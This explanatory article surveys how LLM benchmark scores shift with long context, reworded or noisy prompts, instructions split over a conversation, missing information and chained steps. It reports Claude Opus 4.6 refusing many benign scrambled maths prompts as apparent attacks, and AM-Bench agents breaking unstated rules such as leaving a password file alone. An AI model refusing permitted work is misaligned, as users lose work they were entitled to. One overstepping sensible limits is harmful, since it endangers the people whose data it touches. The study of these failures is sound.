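Developers have also started to replace padded tests with tasks that are naturally long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes only one long-context test, ProgramBench. An agent receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Its context can grow to a million tokens as it works. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks. Anthropic values the test because it resembles practical work, but the test has no short version, so there is no way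 to tell how many checks failed because of length and how many because a program such as a database engine is hard to rebuild.

Tests on real documents have the same ambiguity. GDP.pdf pairs 100 professional requests with dense documents, such as dosage tables and quarterly filings. In Anthropic's June system card, Claude Fable 5 met every grading criterion on only 29.8% of the requests. Length may be only a small part of the difficulty. On another test, which uses old US Treasury bulletins, Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, but 48.1% when the test's maker supplied them as images. The two runs used different software, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but tables and scans can clearly cause errors without any padding.

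### Unnatural filler and slow human readers

People don't normally send a chatbot a sum followed by 25,000 spaces, or a maths problem wrapped in essays about start-ups, so the size of a loss in these experiments is only a limited guide to everyday use. Most of the public chatbot conversations in the earlier surveys were also far too short for these losses to matter. The experiments are more relevant to agents, whose context fills up with files and their own earlier steps, and to people who paste in whole reports.

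Unnatural filler can also make a test too easy. *One Thousand and One Pairs* points out that a needle unrelated to its surroundings stands out from them. In a real contract, the clause that matters sits among fifty others in the same style, several of them about nearly the same thing. Chroma's results only partly fit this explanation, since models found needles more easily in shuffled text than in logically ordered text, whatever the needle's subject. But they also suggest that a coherent document may be harder than shuffled text of the same length. Although blank space is unrealistic filler, it is a good way to test whether distance alone hurts performance.

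Another objection is that people also struggle with long inputs. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and would have forgotten a lot by the end. A model can process the same text in minutes. Du and colleagues did not test people on their padded problems, so their results can't show that people would have done better.

For some jobs, speed outweighs the lost accuracy. Someone sorting through a thousand contracts to decide which ones a lawyer should read can tolerate a few misses and could run the model twice, but a lawyer who needs every termination clause can't tolerate any. Speed also leaves time for remedies, such as having the model recite the relevant passages first or search its notes instead of holding everything in context at once, as Astra can in OpenAI's coding tool. But the objection is about whether a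 model is worth using on long documents, and speed doesn't change the fact that a model scoring 98% on short texts and 70% on long ones has lost 28 points.

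## Experiments that change the wording or add irrelevant material

Researchers have made thousands of edits to benchmark items, without changing the correct answers, to see how much scores depend on clean wording. In Jay's snowball problem, such an edit could add a spelling mistake or an irrelevant fact, change Jay's name to Omar, or replace "2 melt" with "two melt". Most edits change a model's average score by a few points, but they change a larger share of its individual answers.

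### Pairs, averages and flips

In these experiments, the model answers each original item and an altered version of it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 such pairs made from GSM8K problems. In about half of them, the altered version renames the characters, and in the rest it writes the numbers differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Since both versions need the same arithmetic, any difference in score comes from the edit or from chance.

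Suppose that b of n items go from right to wrong after the edit, and c go from wrong to right. Then

change in score = (c − b) / n

share of items that flip = (b + c) / n

Suppose changing the prompts in a 1,000-item benchmark turns 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right. The score falls by only one point, but 110 items flip. (*Fragile Reasoning* counts only changes from right to wrong as flips, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.) Clean prompts overstate a model's performance only if more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the two numbers are equal, the clean score is a fair average, although someone who asks a single question may still get a wrong answer because of how they happened to word it.

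Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while the verdicts on many individual questions change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks of meaning, and tested 13 models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings. In the most extreme case, a small model's accuracy was 16.9% whether it was scored on the original wording or by the most common verdict. Some of its verdicts may have changed only between a wrong answer and no answer, since Faghih and colleagues counted those separately.

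GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original GSM8K problems and averaged 89.7% across different wordings of them. On 15% of the problems, it got some wordings right and others wrong. Faulty paraphrases may explain part of this inconsistency. People who checked a sample agreed that the paraphrase and the original asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and each question had five, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.96⁵). Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

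Altering a question is most likely to change a model's answer when the model was already close to undecided. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions and found that the changed answers were concentrated among questions where the model gave its two favourite options similar probabilities. If a model gives one option 41% and another 39%, a small edit can change its answer, so whether it got the original question right was partly luck.

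### GSM-Symbolic and the smaller kiwis

The best-known experiment of this type is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The new numbers change the answer but not the steps needed to reach it. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The best models lost little, however. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 96% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o from 95.0% to 94.9%.

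*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change for only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The other 12 models may still do worse on the new versions, because a real drop of three or four points is hard to detect with only 100 original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under some critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, a model that truly understood a problem would get every version right.

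Irrelevant facts lowered scores much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems with irrelevant facts like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%, respectively 32 and 19 points lower than on the original problems. These drops are far too large to be due to chance. The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues did not cover them.

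Some additions were less plainly irrelevant. One problem was to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The donation doesn't affect the official answer, but a pupil used to exercises where every number matters might well subtract the donated items, as both OpenAI models did.

The original problems also showed little of o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4o. The two models scored one point apart on those problems, but 14 points apart on the problems with irrelevant facts.

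Later models still had trouble with irrelevant facts, at least in Bangla. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each fell by about 20% when school problems included two irrelevant facts. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of up to 41 points for standard models and 14 to 20 points for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. Losses in English may well be smaller, because models train on much more English.

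### Is the marking to blame?

Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way testers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. They compared two ways of marking multiple-choice questions. In one common method, a program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most likely one as the model's answer, without using a written reply. In the other, the model writes a reply and another model judges whether it matches the answer key.

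On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the first method, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of maths problems, an automatic matching program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

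Hua and colleagues showed that the option-probability method is unreliable on ARC-Challenge, which weakens some of the evidence that models are fragile. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) reports that swapping in easily confused words barely affected average accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers. Tran's examples come from ARC-Challenge and use the option-probability method.

But flips remain even with better marking. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% of those from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Faghih and colleagues found many flips too, although they used free-form questions and treated answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as identical. Rigid marking therefore explains many of the large swings in averages and rankings, but models still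 answer a fair number of questions differently when the wording changes.

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions around a question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself, which is closer to how two people's requests for the same thing might differ.

### Sensitive to wording, or trained on the test?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K problems had ended up in the models' training data, which could be another explanation for their results. When Jay's problem changes, a model that has memorised the answer will probably do worse, but so will a model that has never seen the problem and copes badly with unfamiliar wording.

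In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a suite of academic questions, and tested six models. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points on paraphrases, and by 7.0 points when the question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. They attribute the drops to models having memorised the original questions, but their experiment can't establish this. An indirect description also adds a step of reasoning, as does asking about Saxony instead of Dresden in NoLiMa. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so something may have gone wrong with its answers or their marking.

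The original wording can also lower a model's score. When *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options in multiple-choice questions, some right answers became wrong because they had benefited from a short, familiar phrase, while some wrong answers became right because awkward wording had hidden the model's knowledge.

A better design would reword both old public questions and equally hard ones written after the model's training ended. If rewording lowered the score by 8 points on the old questions and 3 on the new ones, wording would account for about 3 points of the 8-point drop and memorisation for the other 5. This assumes that the rewording made both sets harder by the same amount.

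Długosz and colleagues separated the causes differently, by rewording the worked examples in the prompt and, in some runs, asking the model to write a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. One small model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions once it wrote programs, which suggests that its problem was large numbers. Only two of the 20 models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, also found evidence against the idea that models merely copy. They gave models rules for invented languages without any examples of the correct output. For each rule, at least one model clearly followed it, even though familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong output.

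### Typing errors and the size of the effect

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including versions of GPT and Llama, on three health-related tasks. In some runs they added typing errors and replaced words with similar-sounding ones (such as "deed" for "did"), and in others they removed words. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 results, and fell by more than half in 15.

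Joshi and colleagues describe these results as notable robustness, which seems a little generous given that 119 of the 270 (44%) got clearly worse. But the heaviest settings damaged the text far more than ordinary carelessness would. The 270 results come from only 72 experiments, because each experiment counts once for every performance measure. Removing words did the most harm, but it can delete information the model needs. Typing errors and sound-alike words did less harm.

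Meta's *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of commercial models. It applies several kinds of edit to popular benchmarks. The table shows how much the most harmful edit of each kind lowered scores, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra symbols or blank space at the start or end | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
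|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5% | 6.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

These figures overstate how much a typical edit lowers scores. If several harmless edits each moved a score up or down at random, the worst of them would usually still show a loss. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they couldn't separate random variation from the effect of the wording. Single edits changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, but some of those changes may have been between models with nearly equal scores. GPT-5 also had little chance to reason, and Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen 3 models more accurate and more consistent.

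Leading models that have time to reason can cope with far stranger text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted AIME competition problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards or weaving two problems together letter by letter. For nearly all of these, they told the model how to undo the distortion. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while one small open model lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts, which is a failure for the user but not evidence about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attack.

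If a leading model has time to reason, a clean benchmark probably overstates its average accuracy on prompts with typing errors or changed wording by less than five points. Neither Romanou and colleagues nor Golikov and colleagues tested irrelevant facts that seem relevant, like the small kiwis, so leading models may still lose more accuracy from those.

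## Experiments that leave out information or spread it over a conversation

A misspelt version of Jay's snowball problem still contains all its facts. Some researchers instead remove facts from a request or deliver them one message at a time, which lowers models' scores far more than typing errors do. How much the lower score counts against a model depends on whether it could have found out what was missing.

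### What a guess can achieve

Suppose a request leaves out a detail with k equally likely values, each leading to a different correct answer. A model that answers without asking is right at most 1/k of the time, however capable it is. If Jay's target could be 40, 60, 80 or 100 snowballs, the best possible score is 25%. If two independent details are missing, each with four such values, the best possible score falls to 1/16, or about 6%.

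Real gaps are often easier to fill because some values are likelier than others. If nine in ten people who ask for a summary want less than a page, a model that assumes so will be right nine times in ten. Asking also raises the limit. Take a model that always solves the complete problem, asks about the missing detail on a share q of occasions, and gets the answer whenever it asks. Its expected score is

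q + (1 − q) / k

With k = 4, a model that asks half the time scores 62.5%. If the test doesn't provide replies to questions, asking doesn't help, and no model can score above 1/k.

A low score on incomplete requests can therefore mean that the model failed to ask for the missing information, or that nobody could have done better without it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by spreading all the facts over several messages. The 1/k limit then applies to early answers but no longer applies by the end of the conversation.

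### One instruction in several messages

Laban and Hayashi took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and had a model split each one into separate facts, then reword each fact as something a user might type. Jay's problem became five messages. The first asks how long it will take him to be ready, and the others mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting. To check that nothing had been lost, they put the pieces back together and discarded any instruction on which a model then scored less than 80% of its original score. They reviewed the rest by hand.

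GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given all the pieces and the conversation so far, and at each turn it chose the one piece that fitted best, rephrased it lightly and sent it. The model under test wasn't told that more would follow. Software marked each full answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. The model was scored on its best attempt, but it had only one attempt when given a complete instruction.

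If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered 3 hours. It then has to redo the calculation instead of adjusting its earlier answer.

Laban and Hayashi compared three versions of each instruction:

- **Full:** the original text in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the reworded pieces in one message, as a list.
- **Split:** the pieces spread over a conversation.

The experiments covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Each task had about 100 instructions and each version was run ten times, which produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Most tasks needed under 8,000 tokens of context, so the drop in scores had little to do with very long inputs.

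### Two headline figures and three measures

The paper's introduction describes an average fall from 90 to 65 points, which is a loss of 28%, but its abstract gives the average loss as 39%. To get the 39%, Laban and Hayashi calculated each model's percentage loss on each task and averaged those percentages, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. For example, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.6 to 42.3 on database queries and from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries. The drops are 51 and 13 points, but each is a loss of about 55%.

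The 90-to-65 figure describes the results only loosely, and the 39% figure is a better summary. The first fits Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths, where its score fell from 90.2 to 64.3, but no model scored above 55 on captions or summaries even with the full instruction. Averaging the published scores of all 15 models on the other four tasks gives a fall from about 84 to about 49.

Rewording explains little of this drop. Concatenated prompts contained the same reworded pieces as the conversations but kept 95.1% of the full score. That figure is partly a result of the screening, which had removed instructions that suffered badly from rewording. Because rewording did little harm to the instructions that remained, the drop in their split versions must have come mainly from the conversation.

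Ten runs per instruction also let Laban and Hayashi measure consistency. If S₁ to S₁₀ are a model's scores on one instruction, each between 0 and 100, then

mean score P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

aptitude A = the 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is a model's score on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. When the instructions were split across a conversation, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mostly become less reliable in conversation and lose only a little ability.

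That conclusion depends partly on the measures, which change abruptly on tasks where an answer either passes or fails, as in four of the six here. If a model gets an instruction right in all ten runs, aptitude is 100 and unreliability is 0. If it gets the instruction right in only five runs, aptitude is still 100, but unreliability jumps to 100. The figures do show that models can often solve the split version on a good run, but the mean matters more to someone who holds the conversation once.

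Giving one small fact per message may seem unfair, so Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight facts each and divided them into two to eight pieces. Even two pieces raised GPT-4o's unreliability to 49 points, from 19 with the complete instruction. These instructions were more complicated than most in the main experiment, so splitting a simple request into two messages may do less harm.

### How early answers cause trouble

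Laban and Hayashi propose four causes, one of which is that models answer too soon. In the programming and maths conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first full attempt in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Nearly every model scored higher when its first full attempt came later. This is a correlation, though, and models may wait longer on problems that suit them.

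Models also build on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Their answers grew longer as the conversation went on, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction. The third cause is that models neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations were to the latest batch and only 8% each to the second and third. The last cause is long replies. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the longest replies scored lowest, perhaps because long replies contain more assumptions that the model later treats as facts.

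If models lose track of what the user has told them, repeating it should help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. When the simulated user repeated all its earlier messages at every turn, the score rose to 65.3, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Restating everything in one final message instead raised it to 76.6, recovering about half. However, this final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, and real users don't know in advance which message will be the last.

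Other remedies did even less. Telling GPT-4o that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its average score by about one point. Minimizing the randomness of its output made it much more consistent on full instructions, but left an unreliability of about 30 points on split ones. A difference of a few words early on can still change the course of a conversation. Laban and Hayashi recommend that users ask the model to collect all the requirements into one message, then paste that message into a new chat.

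### Newer models

Every model in that experiment is now old, and Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The Decoder says the new test compared split prompts with concatenated ones. If so, the matching figure for the original experiment is about 36%, and the average loss shrank by about 3 percentage points rather than 6.

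*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models on the full and split versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.137 lower on the split version and Grok 4.5 scored 0.164 lower. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and the small open model Qwen3-14B scored between 0.193 and 0.224 lower. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on full instructions but a larger drop than GPT-5.6 Luna.

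These figures aren't directly comparable with the original ones. Li and colleagues limited each output to 1,000 tokens, which can cut off a long program. They also marked only the final answer, so a model that reached the right answer early and then got it wrong received no credit. GPT-4o lost 0.193 here, but its published scores from the original experiment imply a loss of about 0.28, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. It is safer to compare models within the new study, where Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, a modest improvement for models more than two years apart.

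Losses also depend heavily on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used the same design for 750 factual questions that each require several facts, such as who directed a film starring a particular actor's wife. Before each reply, a search program gave the model relevant passages. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models, average scores fell by 11.7%. Luna lost 5.4 points out of 100, and Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, lost only 0.7. Unreliability still rose by 47%.

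Scores probably fall less on questions with short factual answers, because a model can replace a wrong name without rewriting anything else. Laban and Hayashi expected scores to fall most on tasks such as programming, where each new fact changes the whole solution.

Rewording mattered much more in the search experiment. With a keyword search program called BM25, scores fell by 11.7 points when the reworded pieces arrived together in one message. They recovered by 5.2 points when the pieces were spread over several messages, because each message gave the program another chance to find the right passages. The finding that rewording explains little therefore applies to models working from the conversation alone. In a product that searches for documents, rewording can make the search miss the right passages before the model reads anything.

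### Misread intentions

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the single word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Among the pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose for calling software tools and fell for programming, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful code. The average gain over all tasks and models was only 0.027, a small part of the losses. Earlier replies clearly affect later ones, but they often help, so deleting them all is a poor remedy.

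Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think instead that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. For instance, when a user ignores a wrong answer and adds another fact, a model may take this as approval of what it has done so far. Answering early is also reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since many users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions.

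To test this, they added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear request, which the first model then answers. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 with full instructions (although its four task scores average 91.1) and 48.5 with split ones. Rewriting raised the split score to 72.6, recovering more than half of the loss. GPT-4o-mini gained about 20 points from rewriting but only 3 from a memory tool that stored facts about the user, so forgetting facts is unlikely to be the main problem. Liu and colleagues had also put the pieces in a logical order, which rules out jumbled facts as the cause.

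This is good evidence that the models could solve the tasks, but a user still gets a wrong answer. The rewriting model also had an advantage, because it followed rules drawn from failed conversations paired with the original benchmark instructions. Those rules may fit this simulated user better than they would fit real people.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. This 1/k argument holds only for early messages. By the last message, the user has supplied every fact and a person reading the transcript could work out the request, which is why the rewriting step succeeds. The argument doesn't rule out a better model doing the same rewriting itself, and the smaller losses of some newer models suggest that this is starting to happen.

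The simulated users also behave oddly, giving one fact per message and rarely objecting to a wrong answer. This was by design. Laban and Hayashi checked 200 conversations and found that simulation errors had worked against the model in fewer than 2% of them. They believe that real conversations go worse, because real users change their minds and may never mention everything. In a study they cite, people who had to get the result of a complete instruction by chatting passed on all of it only 34% of the time. On the other hand, a real Jay would probably reply to "3 hours" by pointing out that the model had forgotten the melting. Without real users, it is hard to say whether the simulation overstates or understates the loss.

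### Questions from real patients

For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 real conversation threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer questions, and tested five models on 238 of them. Each model answered the patient's questions in order, with its own earlier answers in the context. GPT-4o compared every answer with the professional's and scored it 0, 50 or 100. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

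This decline resembles the simulated results, but a control experiment suggests that it has a different cause. Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the professionals' own. If the models' mistakes had misled them, their scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third questions fell further, to 50.0, and two other models also did worse. Only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by 3.6 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that the later questions are simply harder.

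That is plausible, but the control doesn't prove it. The models were still answering in the middle of a conversation, so a general difficulty with conversations could lower their scores just as harder questions would. Putting each whole thread into a single prompt, like the concatenated version of Jay's problem, would have distinguished the two explanations. The marking may also be harsher on later questions. When a patient writes little more than "thank you", a doctor may add a warning about symptoms to watch for, and a model that only accepts the thanks loses marks for omitting the warning.

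GPT-5 was also wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 6.3% after a right one. Errors may spread from one answer to the next, but difficult cases would produce the same pattern, because a model would get several questions about the same illness wrong. The experiment also involved no patients, since the models answered questions that people had already asked someone else.

### Coding requests as developers type them

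Coding benchmarks usually describe the whole job in advance, but developers often begin with a line or two and add requirements after seeing the first attempt. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converts 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks into conversations of this kind. Its simulated user imitates the most common type of user found in thousands of real messages to coding agents, an experienced developer who writes short, casual messages and is fussy about details. It can inspect the agent's files before replying, and it reveals requirements one at a time until it has given them all. The final program has to pass the same checks as in the original benchmark.

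| Model | Complete request | Requirements revealed gradually | Increase in number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.9 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 3.3 times |

The two best models lost about half their score when the requirements came gradually. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 also shrank, from 29 points on complete requests to 8, so the complete requests made both models look better and the difference between them look larger. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the complete requests were run only once on 75 tasks, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 6 points.

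The simulated user's fussiness explains little of the loss. When Raghavendra and colleagues used a plainer simulated user that supplied requirements when the agent asked for them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each scored 29.3%, still far below their scores on complete requests. GPT-5.5 also labelled the reasons for failed attempts. About a third of the labels were for ordinary programming errors, another third were for requirements that the agent was given but forgot, and about 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned. These unmentioned requirements are faults in the test, and correcting them would narrow the gap somewhat.

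### Whether agents ask

In the experiments above, the model receives the missing facts whether or not it asks for them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) supplies them only if the agent asks. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps. One task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the gaps. Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work.

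Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. No model scored above 10% on the software tasks.

These drops are so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions passed it at most 5% of the time. Guessing therefore rarely worked, and k in the earlier formula was very large. An agent also had to find every gap to pass. Opus asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each one independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a task on only 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). The benchmark is a good measure of whether agents notice what they don't know, but not of how much they lose on everyday requests, where the obvious guess is often right.

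Some experiments leave out information and don't answer the model's questions about it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in four harnesses on 48 agent tasks in which the goal, the background information or the rules were vague or missing. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57 percentage points. But an agent that stopped to ask what the user wanted got no reply, and its task counted as unfinished, so the test's design caused part of this drop.

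When rules were unclear or missing, agents still completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues marked every run by the original rules, including rules the agent had never seen. This is harsh when a rule is arbitrary, but fairer when it protects something like a file of passwords, which a careful worker would leave alone without being told. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete many unfinished tasks but prevent few of the violations, since an agent that doesn't suspect there is a rule has no reason to ask about it.

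How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness, the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that the same OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, but in 10.5% with OpenCode, another coding tool. A low rate of asking may therefore be due as much to the harness as to the model.

Training also helps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, rewarded a model for correct answers and for withholding an answer when it didn't yet have enough information, and gradually increased the number of instruction pieces in each conversation. Its performance on the split-instruction tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and its rate of correctly withholding an answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to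 ask better questions, and what it learned on either database or software tasks carried over to the other. Both teams trained and tested with simulated users, so it is not yet known how much of the gain would remain with real ones.

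## Experiments that chain tasks together

In Jay's snowball plan, one wrong sum spoiled everything after it. Researchers have measured this effect by having models keep a running total, edit one document 20 times, and add features to programs the models had written. Small errors add up over a long job, but rarely at the rate the simplest formula predicts.

### From one step to fifty

Suppose a model gets each step of a job right with probability s, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the job. Its chance of getting n steps right in a row is

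P = sⁿ

If a model scores 99% on separate steps (s = 0.99) and its errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right is 90% for a ten-step job, 61% for fifty steps and 37% for a hundred.

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln s

If each step succeeds independently, a model with 98% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 34 steps without an error. The number rises to 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the number of steps, but a benchmark that tests steps separately would show the improvement from 99% to 99.5% as half a percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue on these grounds in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can create a false impression of slowing progress. If the formula holds, scores on separate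 tasks make models look better at long jobs than they are, while also making their improvement look smaller.

The formula assumes that s is constant, errors are independent and no errors are repaired. If a model or a checker catches and fixes a share r of the errors without causing new ones, the success rate per step rises from s to s + r(1 − s). With s = 0.99 and r = 0.8, the rate per step becomes 0.998, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to 90%. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes one way to do this, a "verification loop", in which the system acts, observes the result by a different route from the one that produced it, compares it with the request and corrects any mismatch. The separate route is needed because a process can't detect many of the faults it creates.

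Uneven difficulty can raise or lower the share of jobs a model finishes, even when its average accuracy per step stays at 99%. If a model always gets 49 steps of a 50-step job right and has a 50% chance on the other, it finishes half of its jobs. If it makes no mistakes on half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, it finishes 68% of 50-step jobs. Correlated errors also leave more runs free of mistakes. In the extreme case, a model that gets every step wrong in 1% of runs and every step right in the rest would finish 99% of its jobs.

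### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents, with minutes in place of steps. The data came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and covered 170 tasks, many of them in software. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

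S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is its half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, and took it as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

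The half-life model predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that such tasks are four to six times shorter than the half-life. Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Ord now thought that the risk of failure per minute probably falls as a task goes on, which would make agents better at very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse at short ones.

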